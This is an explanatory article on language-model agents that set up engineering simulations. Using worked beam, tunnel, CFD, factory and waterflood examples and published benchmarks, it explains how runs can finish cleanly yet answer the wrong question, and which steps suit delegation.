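# Language-model agents in engineering simulation: where autonomy helps and where unchecked parameter choices hide errors

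## Simulation pipelines, and what a language-model agent does in one

Engineering simulation means using a computer to predict how a physical object or process will behave, such as how far a floor sags or how much drag a wing produces. A program called a solver computes an approximate solution to the physical equations. It reads one or more input files that specify the geometry, equations, materials, conditions and numerical settings. Engineers traditionally wrote these files themselves, but since about 2024 researchers have built agents to write them. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop, writing files, running programs, reading the output and deciding what to do next.

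A beam is enough to show how such a run can go wrong. Suppose someone asks for the sag at the middle of a steel beam 4 metres long, "held at both ends", under a uniform load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. The ends may rest on simple supports, which stop them moving up or down but let them rotate, as a plank does on two trestles. Or they may be clamped, as if cast into a wall, so that they cannot rotate either. The same equation governs both beams:

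EI v″″ = w

Here v is the deflection at each point, w the load per unit length, E the stiffness of the material and I a number for the shape of the cross-section. Solving the equation takes four conditions, two at each end. Both beams have v = 0 at the ends. A simple support adds v″ = 0 (no bending moment), while a clamp adds v′ = 0 (no slope). With x measured from one end and L the length, the solutions are:

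- simple supports: v = wx(L³ − 2Lx² + x³)/(24EI), which is 5wL⁴/(384EI) at mid-span
- clamped ends: v = wx²(L − x)²/(24EI), which is wL⁴/(384EI) at mid-span

The textbook appendix *Slopes and Deflections of Beams* lists the mid-span deflection for simple supports, and Engineering ToolBox's *Beams* lists it for clamped ends. With E = 210 gigapascals and I = 2 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴, the beam sags 7.9 mm on simple supports and 1.6 mm between clamps. If the design allows 5 mm, only the clamped beam passes.

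Both runs complete without an error message, and both numbers are believable for a steel beam. If the input file has clamps and the building has simple supports, the 1.6 mm is a hidden error, meaning that the quantity of interest (the number someone ran the simulation to obtain) is wrong although nothing in the output looks wrong. The American Wood Council's *Beam Design Formulas with Shear and Moment Diagrams* (2007) lists "simple beam" and "beam fixed at both ends" separately among its 32 cases, so an engineer who uses it has to pick one, but someone can type a request to an agent without specifying the supports.

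### From the request to the report

The NPARC Alliance, a partnership between NASA and the US Air Force on flow software, divides a computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulation into twelve steps in its *CFD Analysis Process*. Structural analysis follows much the same steps, with forces and displacements in place of pressures and velocities.

Work starts from a request that describes, in ordinary language or documents, the simulation someone wants. At this stage, the questions on the NPARC list are what the objective is, which parts of the geometry matter, what the operating conditions are, whether two dimensions are enough or the problem needs three, and whether the flow is steady or changes with time. A request seldom covers all of these, so whoever builds the model has to answer the rest.

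The next step is to define the geometry, which means specifying the object's dimensions and deciding which bolt holes and rounded corners to leave out. A flow problem also needs a boundary around the air being simulated. Part of that boundary is the surface of the object, and the rest is an imaginary surface through which air enters and leaves.

The modeller then picks equations and material values. For the beam, these are E, I and the assumption that it bends only slightly and springs back. For a wing, they include the density and viscosity of air and usually a turbulence model, which is a set of extra equations that approximate the effect of eddies too small to compute. These choices can depend on a single number in the request. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation*, the perfect-gas model of air is adequate for typical engine inlets, but a simulation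 may need a more elaborate model above about 700 kelvin and may need to include chemical reactions above 2,000 kelvin.

Boundary conditions set what happens at the edge of the simulated region, such as a support, a load or an inflow speed. Initial conditions give the state at the start. They are part of the physics in a problem that changes with time, but in a steady problem they are only a first guess that the solver improves.

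The mesh divides the region into small cells, and the time step divides the simulated period into short intervals. Someone has to choose the cell size, where the cells should be smaller, and the step length. Large cells or long steps leave a discretisation error, which is the difference between the equations and their cell-by-cell approximation.

Then the solver runs. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *FEM-Bench*, describe the sequence for the finite-element method, the usual one for structures. The program rewrites the governing equations in an integral form, describes the unknown within each cell by simple functions, evaluates the integrals numerically and assembles the pieces into one large algebraic system. The beam shows what this amounts to. Cut it into two elements, and there are three nodes, each with a deflection and a rotation, so six unknowns. Simple supports set two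 of them to zero, and clamps set four. That is the entire difference between the two input files: two extra zeros. For the clamped beam, symmetry leaves a single equation for the mid-span sag,

(192EI/L³) v = wL/2

and its solution is again wL⁴/(384EI).

Post-processing extracts the quantity of interest, such as a drag coefficient, from the computed field. The drag coefficient is the drag force divided by ½ρV²A, where ρ is the air density, V the speed and A a reference area. For the same computed flow over a wing, using the frontal area as A gives a much larger coefficient than using the area seen from above. Before the report, NPARC adds a comparison with other results and a set of repeat runs with changed settings. The report should then document every earlier step.

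### Physical, numerical and post-processing parameters

The values set in a simulation pipeline fall into three kinds. Ansys' *Steps in Solving Your CFD Problem*, part of a commercial solver's documentation, ends by telling users to consider revising the "numerical or physical model parameters". The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* makes a similar distinction between the conceptual model, which contains the equations with their boundary and initial conditions, and the computational model, which contains the number of grid points and the inputs to the algorithms.

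| Kind | Beam | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: defines the problem | length, E, I, load, type of support | shape, air speed, viscosity, turbulence model |
| Numerical: controls the approximation | number and type of elements | cell sizes, time step, tolerances, iteration limit |
| Post-processing: turns the field into a number | where to read the deflection, and relative to what | reference area, averaging period |

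The distinction matters because the kinds of parameter need different tests. A numerical parameter is well chosen if refining it further, for example by making the cells smaller, barely changes the answer. No such test exists for the supports, because the clamped beam still sags 1.6 mm on a mesh a thousand times finer. A wrong reference area is the easiest mistake to fix, since anyone with the saved output can correct it without another run if they know which area was used in the formula.

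The distinction is not always clear. For example, the distance from a wing to the outer edge of the simulated air looks like geometry in the input file, but the real atmosphere has no such edge. The analyst chooses the distance so that it does not affect the result.

### What residuals and convergence mean

A realistic mesh can produce a system of millions of equations, which the solver usually solves by repeatedly correcting an approximate solution. The residual measures how far the current solution is from satisfying the equations. *Solution and algorithm control*, from the manual of the widely used open-source flow package OpenFOAM, defines it as the size of the difference between the left and right sides after substituting in the current solution, scaled so that it does not depend on the size of the problem.

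In structural analysis the residual is a force. LUSAS's *The Residual Convergence Criterion* defines it as the applied load minus the internal force developed in the structure, and expresses it as a percentage of the load. In the single equation for the clamped beam, the load on the middle node is 20,000 newtons. A trial sag of 1.5 mm produces an internal force of 18,900 newtons, so the residual is 5.5%. At 1.587 mm the residual is zero. The beam on simple supports also reaches a residual of zero, at 7.9 mm.

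OpenFOAM's linear solvers, which solve the algebraic equations within each larger step, stop when the residual falls below a set tolerance, when its ratio to the starting residual falls below a relative tolerance, or when the number of iterations reaches its maximum, however large the residual still is. In the manual's example file, the pressure tolerance is 10⁻⁶ and the relative tolerance is 0.05, so a pressure solve can end once the residual has dropped to a twentieth of its starting value. The file sets the relative tolerance to 0 for the last pressure solve in each time step, which disables the relative condition for that solve.

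A run can reach iterative convergence without reaching grid convergence, so a claim of "convergence" should specify which kind. The NPARC glossary defines iterative convergence as the results approaching a fixed value as the iterations proceed, and grid convergence as the results approaching the solution of the original continuous equations as the cells and time steps shrink.

There is also no universal threshold for a "small enough" residual. Ansys' *Numerical Errors* notes that each code scales its residuals differently, which makes general thresholds impractical. NASA's guide to its Wind-US flow solver defines the residual as the change in the solution over one iteration, and warns that it may fall by only about a factor of 100 for complicated shapes. The slides *ICC and GCC*, written for a workshop on predicting aircraft lift, add that a low residual alone does not guarantee closeness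 to the true solution on the given grid. All three recommend also plotting the quantity of interest, such as drag, to see whether it has stopped changing.

How much a completed run proves depends on the solver. JutulDarcy, a simulator for fluids in underground rock, does not finish unless its errors in conserving mass are below set tolerances and its nonlinear solver has converged. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a completed JutulDarcy run as a certificate of validity with respect to the governing equations. This is much stronger evidence than the absence of a crash, but it applies only to the equations as specified in the input file.

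### Verification, validation and fidelity to the request

Engineers distinguish between verifying and validating a simulation. Verification means checking whether the program solves its equations accurately, typically by comparing its output with exact results. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment* applies the term both to the code in general and to the individual calculation. Validation means checking whether the equations describe reality, by comparing the output with experiment.

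A simulation of the wrong beam can pass both checks. The computed 1.6 mm matches the exact formula for clamped ends, and a real beam set rigidly into two heavy blocks and loaded in a laboratory would also deflect by close to 1.6 mm. Neither comparison tests whether the user wanted clamped ends. That is a matter of fidelity to the request, the agreement between the problem encoded in the input file and the problem the user asked for. Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026) warn in *Talking to your simulator* that a simulation can be valid in its syntax, converge numerically "and still answer the wrong question".

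Validation could in principle check fidelity to the request, but in practice it assumes it. The formal definition in the NPARC glossary judges a model from the perspective of its "intended uses", and a load test on the finished floor would expose the wrong supports. But engineers mostly simulate things that nobody has built yet. For predictions beyond the tested cases, according to the glossary, the best anyone can do is point to the verification results and the most similar validation case, and picking that case requires knowing what the request meant. Verification assumes fidelity by definition, since it starts from a given set of equations.

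### The agent's loop and its tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a structured instruction, such as a command to run a file. An ordinary program carries out the instruction and returns the output as text, which the model uses to produce its next step. JutulGPT, which Lie and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF built around JutulDarcy, does this in a three-phase loop. The agent first reads the request and looks for modelling choices that the request leaves open. It either settles them itself and logs the assumption, or asks the user. It then looks up documentation and examples and writes the code that sets up the simulation. Finally, it runs the code, reads the errors and the solver's diagnostics, and revises if something failed.

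The agent can search the documentation by keyword, look up function descriptions and find worked examples. A linter, a program that inspects code without running it, catches some mistakes early. The agent can also run code, issue terminal commands, and read, write and list files.

When the beam problem goes through such a loop, the agent reads "held at both ends", finds an example with fixed ends and writes an input file on that pattern. The first run stops because the file lacks a cross-section. The agent reads the error message, adds the missing lines and runs the file again. The run completes, and the agent reports 1.6 mm. Nothing in this process prompted the agent to recheck the supports.

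Some systems split the loop among several agents. *SwarmFoam* (2026), which drives OpenFOAM, uses six agents, one each to read the text and images, plan the files, write them, run the case, trace errors to the file at fault, and write the plotting code. *AutoMOOSE* (2026), built to simulate how the internal structure of materials evolves, also uses six, but one of them checks the output for violations of physical laws.

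### Choices that engineers once made by hand

In *AutoMOOSE*, agents write the whole input file for the MOOSE solver, which users would otherwise write by hand. The file specifies the mesh, the field variables, the terms of the equations, the boundary conditions, the solver settings and the quantities to extract. Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026), in their survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, name meshing, time stepping and discretisation as choices that have traditionally required an expert, and show that agents have taken them over unevenly. Foam-Agent sets up and meshes OpenFOAM cases, while ChatCFD takes an existing mesh and writes the rest. AutoFEA writes the input file for a structural solver step by step, then uses a language model to check the file against the request before running it. In any of these systems, the software may also fill in values that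 neither the user nor the agent chose.

Other designs leave the language model much less to decide. In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026), a parser turns the request into a structured specification, a validator checks the specification for physical consistency, and a template produces the solver script. An engineer can insert a hand-written specification at any stage to find out which stage introduced an error. *CFD Forge* (2026) matches each request to a registered family of flow problems. The family determines the physical assumptions, the allowed inputs, the numerical recipe and the corrections that the agent may attempt, and the result must meet prescribed criteria to be accepted.

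Such constraints remove many chances to choose badly, but they limit the system to problems that someone has prepared for. They help less with the beam. A template with a field for the type of support makes the choice visible, but a parser still has to fill that field from the words "held at both ends". If it wrongly chooses clamps, a check for physical consistency won't catch the error, because a clamped beam is physically consistent.

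## Deciding which steps to hand to an agent

Agents save the most time when an engineer already knows which model to build and the remaining work is building it. *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling* (Duangsano, Chao and colleagues, 2026) compares the build times and results of agents and an experienced engineer who built the same twelve tunnel models.

### Twelve tunnels under Bangkok

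Boring a tunnel through soft ground makes the surface above it sink into a shallow trough, which can damage buildings. Engineers approximate the cross-section of the trough with the curve

S(x) = S_max exp(−x²/2i²)

Here x is the horizontal distance from the tunnel's centre line, S_max the greatest settlement, and i the distance from the centre to the steepest point of the curve. Since deeper tunnels cause wider troughs, engineers write i = kZ, where Z is the depth of the tunnel's axis. The quantities of interest are S_max and k.

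The study used PLAXIS 3D, a commercial finite-element program for soil and rock. Engineers normally use its graphical interface to enter the soil layers, materials, tunnel lining, mesh and groundwater, and then to define a sequence of stages in which the boring machine advances one ring of lining at a time. The agents instead operated the program through 19 tools, most of which perform a single action, such as adding a soil layer.

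An orchestrator ran three other agents in order. A geometry agent built the ground and the tunnel, and a calculation agent added the mesh, the groundwater and the schedule of advances. A verification agent compared the model with the original specification, once before meshing and again before the solver started, without access to the notes of the agents that built it. The run stopped if a check failed, with no second attempt allowed.

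The agents could also read fifteen files of domain knowledge. Some describe Bangkok's groundwater conditions and its soil layers, including their stiffness and strength. Others explain how to use PLAXIS or cover tunnelling practice, such as whether a quoted pressure applies at the tunnel's axis or its crown. Before model building began, an agent extracted each value from the specification and labelled its origin.

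The twelve problems varied the tunnel's depth and size, the machine's settings, the surface load, and the groundwater. The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time, or changed the language model. The model was Claude Opus 5 unless the table lists another.

| Variant | Models built | Passed the audit | Mean build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, by hand | 12 of 12 | no audit | 24.6 min |
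| Full system | 12 of 12 | 12 | 6.1 min |
| One agent doing everything | 12 of 12 | 12 | 4.9 min |
| No verification agent during the build | 12 of 12 | 11 | 3.4 min |
| No knowledge files | 0 of 12 | 0 | none |
| Full system with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 | none |

The full system was faster than the expert on every problem, taking 73 minutes in total against the expert's 296, a saving of about 18 minutes per model. These times exclude reading the specification before a manual build, the review that should follow an automated one, and the solver run, which takes hours. For a single tunnel, a careful review could take as long as the time saved. The agents are more useful for a study that needs dozens of similar models.

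The results also agreed closely. Across all the variants, the researchers compared 86 solved models with the expert's, and 83 were within 1.01% of the expert's value for greatest settlement (S_max) and 1.21% for k. For a tunnel 20 metres deep in stiff clay, the expert's model gave a greatest settlement of 12.87 mm and the agents' gave 12.83 mm.

All three exceptions occurred because an agent misread a value in the specification. In two of them, the agent left out a surface load of 20 kilonewtons per square metre, and the calculated settlement was 5.5% too low. Both runs completed normally because a tunnel without a surface load is a valid problem.

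Comparing the number of elements in the mesh is quicker and needs no solver run. Of 111 models, 107 had exactly as many elements as the reference model for the same problem. The other four came from the problem with the surface load and had 97,812 elements instead of 138,258. But this comparison can't detect errors in material values, pressures or the order of the construction stages, because none of these changes the mesh.

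### What the knowledge files contributed

Without the knowledge files, the agents built nothing, even though they had the same tools and language model. Eleven of the twelve attempts failed within seconds, when the agent tried to assign materials to the soil layers. In the remaining attempt, the agent worked for more than two hours before the pre-meshing check found that the agent had not divided the soil layers at the depths the team's groundwater method requires.

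These are local conventions, and an agent can't derive them from general knowledge of soil mechanics. A firm that wants similar results would first have to write down its own conventions, and the 6.1 minutes do not include the expert time that takes.

Dividing the work among four agents mattered much less. A single agent built all twelve simulation models and was faster. The choice of language model acted as a threshold. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each built all twelve, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 built none. The researchers call the Haiku result provisional because they changed the software around the agents partway through the study. Three OpenAI models, run in a different agent program, built between 50% and 92% of their simulation models.

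Duangsano and colleagues conclude that the reliability problem lies in reading the specification rather than generating code. Their design made this conclusion likely because every variant passed its extracted values to the same researcher-written scripts. Two agents that read the same values would therefore produce the same model. An agent that writes its own solver code can fail in more ways.

Each variant in the study attempted each problem only once, so the results do not show how often an agent would misread the same specification if it tried again. All twelve problems use two idealised soil profiles from one city. The researchers have not yet planted faults to measure how many the verification agent misses.

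A simulation can match the expert's and still be wrong about the ground. In the four problems where the tunnel runs through sand, the simulated k is about 0.59, nearly the same as in the expert's models, while measurements in Bangkok suggest about 0.4. For a tunnel 30 metres deep, that makes i nearly 18 metres instead of 12, so the model predicts settlement under buildings that the real trough might not reach. The researchers suspect that the specification gives the wrong stiffness for sand. Checking a model against the specification would not reveal such an error.

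### Finished runs and correct answers

In the tunnel study, nearly every model that ran was also correct by the expert's standard. In fluid dynamics benchmarks, where agents write more of the input themselves, far more cases run than are correct. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) includes FoamBench, a set of OpenFOAM cases for testing agents. FoamBench has 110 basic cases, which are variations on 11 of the software's tutorials, and 16 advanced cases designed by experts. The best system, Foam-Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, executed 83.6% of the basic cases and succeeded on 34%.

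To count as a success, a case had to run and its computed field had to match a reference field. With yⱼ for the reference values and ŷⱼ for the agent's, the error is

Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / Σyⱼ²

and the limit is 10%. Squaring makes the test more lenient than it sounds. A result that is 30% too high at every point has an error of 0.3² = 9%, and passes.

The test can also be too strict, since a correct flow pattern computed on a different mesh may not match the reference point by point. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*. Their agent, FlamePilot, executed all 16 advanced cases but succeeded on only seven (43.8%). They inspected its results by hand, found the flow fields physically plausible, and judged some of its meshes better than the reference. Some of the nine failures may have been correct, but a hidden error can also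 produce a plausible flow field, so this kind of inspection can't show how many were.

One way around the problem is to test the quantity that each task requires. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *EasyFoam* for FoamBench and for their own harder benchmark, ExtFoamBench, whose 100 tasks include car bodies, supersonic jets, rising bubbles and pumps. They accept a result only if the whole workflow completes, the solution is numerically sound, and the quantities of interest meet criteria set for that task.

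| Source and system | Cases | Executed | Correct by the benchmark's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somasekharan and colleagues: Foam-Agent | 110 basic | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Somasekharan and colleagues: Foam-Agent | 16 advanced | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues: FlamePilot | 16 advanced | 100% | 43.8% |
| Yin and colleagues: EasyFoam | 126 from FoamBench | 97.6% | 41.3% |
| Yin and colleagues: EasyFoam | 100 from ExtFoamBench | 72.0% | 6.0% |

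The systems in these rows used different language models and were evaluated on two different tests, so their scores can't be used to rank them. By 2026, the execution rate on FoamBench was close to its maximum, but the correctness rate was still below half.

Execution rate is also a poor guide for choosing between agents. When Yin and colleagues ran several agents on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Foam-Agent executed 59.5% of the FoamBench tasks and ChatCFD 34.9%. Yet ChatCFD produced about four times as many acceptable results, 16.7% against 4.0%.

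Strict thresholds do not explain the low scores on ExtFoamBench. Three older systems, Foam-Agent, ChatCFD and MetaOpenFOAM, had no accepted results there, even after the researchers doubled the allowed errors. EasyFoam produced 56 numerically sound solutions whose quantities of interest failed the test. In 51 of those, the agent extracted the requested numbers, but at least one number disagreed with the reference. An engineer without the reference could have accepted these results as correct.

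### Why errors with messages are the easy ones

Much of the work in running a solver is matching its syntax and connecting its programs, and mistakes here usually stop the run with an error message. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that entered "perfectGas" as the type of gas mixture. OpenFOAM stopped, reported an unknown mixture type and listed "pureMixture" as the supported option. The agent changed the word and the run went ahead. The message had shown where the mistake was and which value was permitted, and a rerun was enough to test the repair.

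*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai et al., 2026) measured how much such messages help. The team, which includes engineers at Shanghai Ultradimension Technology, gave an agent 50 simple structural problems for Ansys' MAPDL solver and ran each one three times under each repair strategy. With a single attempt and no repair, the agent completed 69% of the runs. Fixed repair rules raised this to 77%, and letting the language model read the error log and rewrite the script raised it to 93%.

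"Completed" meant only that the run produced an output image. Human raters also scored the images from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 2.74 without repair to 3.59 with log reading, so the extra runs had some value. Some of the gain may come from repeated attempts, since the log-reading agent could run its script up to four times.

On harder problems, repairing errors increases the share of runs that finish more than the share that are correct. In CFDLLMBench, adding a step that reviews errors raised Foam-Agent's execution rate on the basic cases from 37.3% to 83.6%, but its success rate only from 20.0% to 33.6%.

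Yin and colleagues separated the effects of repair and domain knowledge on 63 FoamBench tasks. A general coding agent completed 49 tasks and had 23 accepted. With written guidance on fluid simulation but no repair, it completed 51 and had 31 accepted. Adding repair raised the totals to 63 and 35. Domain knowledge accounted for most of the gain in accepted tasks, as in the tunnel study, while repair accounted for most of the gain in completed ones.

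Having the agent copy a worked example is another way to supply knowledge. In the assessment of coding agents, Xiao and colleagues gave an agent nine cases that closely resemble OpenFOAM tutorials. With a general prompt, the agent completed four. When the researchers told it to copy the nearest tutorial, change as little as possible and use the logs to repair failures, it completed all nine, and seven results closely matched the reference.

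The next four tests simulated flow past an obstacle, and the agent had to make the mesh itself. With MiniMax-M2.1, two of the meshes did not contain the obstacle properly. In a third case, the agent reused a tutorial's mesh and left the cylinder where the tutorial had it. A channel without an obstacle is a valid mesh, so there is no reason to expect an error message. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, produced reasonable flows in all four cases, so some tasks that were unsafe to delegate become safer as models improve.

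A copied example can also bring in unwanted settings. In one EasyFoam test, the task called for 500 iterations, but a stopping rule left over from the tutorial ended the run after 145, and the solver exited normally. The version of the agent without repair detected the conflict but did not fix it, while the full version removed the rule and reran the case.

### Letting the model fill in a form

An alternative is to limit the model to filling in a form for fixed solver templates, as in *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*. Its five templates, which people wrote and tested, cover elastic materials, rubber-like materials, permanent deformation, thermal stress and fracture. They match known solutions to within 1% on the smoother problems and within about 5% on the harder ones. The paper contrasts this with a benchmark for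 COMSOL, a commercial simulation package, in which the best agent wrote executable commands 88% of the time but did not solve any problem fully correctly.

The model still has to fill in the form correctly. In a test of 15 requests, it produced a valid form on the first attempt for nine. The other six (40%) failed validation, so the software returned the error to the model, which revised the form until it passed. Across the ten requests with known answers, 97.1% of the extracted fields were correct.

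Three of the 15 requests were deliberately invalid, and the system turned these into valid forms too. This helps if the user made a slip, but it also lets someone ask for an impossible simulation and receive the result of a possible one. For example, the validator requires enough supports to stop the whole object from drifting. If a request describes too few, the system could satisfy the validator by adding a support that the user never mentioned. The system can also refuse, as it did when a request for a bracket omitted the material and most of the supports and loads.

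Each new kind of physics needs a new template, and the current ones can't handle parts that touch and separate. The language model still has to write geometry code for unusual shapes, and its code worked for nine of ten test shapes. The design suits an organisation that runs the same few analyses many times. The system took one request and simulated 25 plates with different thicknesses and hole sizes in under three minutes, using fixed code to generate the combinations.

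### A factory model that exposed an expert's error

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tried agents on factory simulation at industrial scale. The agents assembled models from tested building blocks in a simulator called SimuLean. A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down, and records output and waiting times. It does not compute a physical field.

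Claude Opus 5.5 built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts at 18 tasks, typically in about two minutes. A model counted as valid if its output and machine use were within 5% of a reference model's, and its waiting times and queue contents within 15%. The two researchers also built two of the models by hand, which took them 12 to 14.5 minutes each, compared with about a minute and a half for the agent. Working without the agent, one of them made the same silent error in both models by typing an average time into a field for a rate.

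The main experiment comprised 243 attempts, with two language models and several versions of the tools. 207 attempts produced valid simulation models, six ran into a usage limit, and the other 30 produced models that ran without an error but gave wrong answers. In half of those 30, the agent had paused two stations during the operator's break but not the operator, so the simulator counted the break as work. The factory's output was correct, but the operator appeared busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. In two other models, the agent read minutes as hours. It found the best arrangement of buffers but reported an output 60 times too low.

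The industrial case was a robotised workshop that welds steel foundations for offshore wind turbines. Other researchers had published a design study of it, using a model that experts built in the commercial package FlexSim. An agent received a specification of about 2,400 words and modelled the workshop without human guidance, several times in SimuLean and several times in Python.

The published expert model estimated 4.84 working days per foundation, while three Python models gave between 5.11 and 5.14. Because all three differed from the published value by about the same amount, the researchers checked the expert model stage by stage and found that one assembly step occupied the wrong crane. Correcting this changed the expert model's result to 4.98 days. Nine new models that agents built from a corrected specification gave results within 0.4% of that figure.

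Six SimuLean models that the agent built from the first specification gave results ranging from 4.86 to 5.12 days. Each came with a plausible report, so anyone who had commissioned only one model would have seen no sign of the disagreement.

The choice of tool also affected time and cost. A run in SimuLean took about 100 minutes and 39 dollars, while writing and running the Python version took 14 minutes and about 2 dollars. But SimuLean provides a three-dimensional model that a plant engineer can inspect without reading code. The experiment reproduced a published design at a university, so it shows what an agent can do with a problem of industrial size but does not measure savings in a firm's daily work.

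### Dividing the work

FlamePilot's combustion case shows one way to divide a simulation between an agent and a researcher. The researcher supplied a paper about a burner, and the agent extracted the settings, built the simulation and ran it. The first results differed markedly from measurements. The agent then searched other papers the researcher had supplied and proposed changes. The researcher decided which constant of the turbulence model to adjust and refined the mesh by hand, and the agent ran the resulting parameter study. The process took a few hours, most of it solver time.

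An agent suits steps where a mistake stops the program or a simple test can catch it. Tested code should handle operations that don't change between jobs, such as assembling the equations. A person needs to confirm choices that depend on what the user meant, because the solver will run even if the agent picks the wrong meaning. These choices include definitions that look like routine arithmetic. In the tunnel study, the volume of lost ground as a percentage of the tunnel's volume rises by 4 to 11% if someone calculates the tunnel's volume from the size of the lining instead of the size of the boring machine's shield.

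| Step | Delegate to the agent | Leave to fixed code | Confirm with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | extract values, list gaps and contradictions | check units and required fields | missing values, ambiguous words, the quantity of interest |
| Define the geometry | write or adapt the geometry script | measure dimensions, check that every named part exists | simplifications, and a picture of the shape |
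| Choose equations and materials | find candidate models and values | solve the equations, look up approved material data | the physical model and the main material values |
| Set supports, loads and flow conditions | translate confirmed conditions into the solver's syntax | list everything the input file applies | type of support, size and place of each load |
| Make the mesh and set the time step | propose settings, repair meshing failures | repeat the run with finer settings and compare | the accuracy that the decision needs |
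| Run the solver | start jobs, read logs, fix syntax | limit retries, record every change | any repair that changes the physical problem |
| Extract the result | write scripts for plots and tables | compute the quantity from a fixed formula | reference areas, locations and averaging periods |
| Write the report | draft the text | insert numbers from the saved output | whether the result is fit for its use |

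## Turning words in a request into numbers

A solver accepts only numbers and named options, so the agent must convert every adjective in a request into one or the other before a run can start. It does this while writing the input file, which records the number but not the word it came from. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a paper on agents for multi-physics simulation, warns that a model can combine individually valid components into a setup that differs from the request.

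### Where a request leaves a number open

| Gap | Words or figures in the request | What they could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vague magnitude | an "unfavourable" waterflood, a "fine" mesh | oil twice as viscous as water, or fifty times |
| Missing reference point | a tunnel axis at 80 m | 80 m below ground, or 80 m above some datum |
| Missing unit or standard state | a box size of 100; a gas flow in "standard" litres | kiloparsecs or megaparsecs; litres at 0 °C or at 20 °C |
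| Several technical meanings | "tunnel diameter" | the boring machine's shield, or the narrower lining |
| Misread source | a lining ring 1.4 m long | the ring's length, which an agent took for the size of the whole model |

In the Bangkok tunnel study, the specifications give the height of the tunnel axis as 80 m on a scale that sets the ground surface at 100 m, so the axis is 20 m deep. An agent that overlooks the scale could place it 80 m deep. With gas flows, the error from misreading a reference point is smaller and harder to spot, since a "standard" litre holds about 7% more gas if the standard temperature is 0 °C than if it is 20 °C.

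Sometimes careful reading isn't enough to settle what an ambiguous term means. A published set of settlement measurements from Bangkok defined D only as "tunnel diameter". Duangsano and colleagues identified the diameter by recalculating the volume losses in the published table. The shield diameter of 6.58 m reproduced every printed value to within 0.01%.

An agent can also misread a value when the request is complete. Besides the agent that mistook the ring length for the size of the model, another in the same study gave the fill near the surface a weight of 18.5 kilonewtons per cubic metre instead of the specified 17. Reading the document a second time doesn't always expose such a mistake. The two tunnel runs that missed the surface load produced settlements that agreed to about one part in 10¹⁶, even though they took place on different days and used language models from different companies.

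Extraction from scientific papers has the same weakness. *SIMAGENTS* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reads a cosmology paper and writes the parameter files for MP-Gadget, a program that simulates how matter in the universe clumps together. One agent reads the paper, another reads the software manual, and they exchange drafts. In a test on 41 published simulations, the system found 99.55% of the parameters it should have found, and 97.80% of those it reported were correct. Each file took about two minutes to produce and cost about 25 cents, while a researcher typically needs hours to write one.

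These percentages are per parameter, but a simulation needs all of its parameters to be right. The system still made an average of 0.46 value errors per simulation, where a value error is a plausible parameter with a wrong number or unit. If these errors are spread randomly across simulations, about 37% of simulations would contain at least one (author's estimate). A single agent that read both documents made 0.97 value errors per simulation, and two agents without separate roles made 1.21, so dividing the work helped more than adding an agent.

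Zhang and colleagues show the effect of one such error by running a simulation in a box 100 megaparsecs per h wide and again in a box 100 kiloparsecs per h wide, where h is a number that expresses how fast the universe expands. The second box was a thousand times too narrow, and the simulated matter formed drastically different structures. They note that value errors often pass sanity checks and go unnoticed during the simulation. Invented parameters, which averaged 0.30 per simulation, were easier to detect and filter out.

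### An "unfavourable" waterflood

Oil companies inject water into a reservoir to push the oil towards producing wells. Engineers call this displacement unfavourable if the water moves more easily than the oil ahead of it, because the water then tends to reach the wells early and leave oil behind. The word doesn't specify how much more easily the water moves. For one "unfavorable" waterflood, the JutulGPT agent of Lie and colleagues chose viscosities of 0.5 centipoise for water and 5 for oil. In another run, its initial reasoning reversed the meanings of favourable and unfavourable.

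A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the number. The calculation is the author's. Water enters one end of a uniform block of rock whose pores are full of oil, and pushes the oil out at the other end. Gravity, capillary forces and compression are small enough to ignore. The terms are:

- S, the water saturation, is the fraction of the pore space that holds water.
- The relative permeability of a fluid is the fraction of the rock's permeability available to it while it shares the pores. "Quadratic" means S² for water and (1 − S)² for oil.
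- "No residual saturations" means that neither fluid leaves a remainder that can't flow.
- m is the viscosity of water divided by the viscosity of oil.
- One pore volume is the total volume of the pores, which serves as the unit for injected water.
- Breakthrough is the moment when water first reaches the outlet.

At any point in the rock, water makes up this share of the flow:

f(S) = S² / (S² + m(1 − S)²)

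Because water is neither created nor lost, each saturation travels at a speed proportional to the slope f′(S). Some of the higher saturations travel faster than the lower ones ahead of them, so they catch up and form a sharp front. The front itself moves at a speed proportional to f(S)/S, the water arriving divided by the water needed to fill the rock to saturation S. The saturation just behind the front keeps pace with it, which gives the condition f′(S) = f(S)/S. Its solution is

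S = √(m/(1 + m))

and the front reaches the outlet after 1/f′(S) = 2(1 + m)S(1 − S) pore volumes of injected water.

| Oil viscosity compared with water | m | Saturation at the front | Breakthrough (pore volumes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 50 times | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

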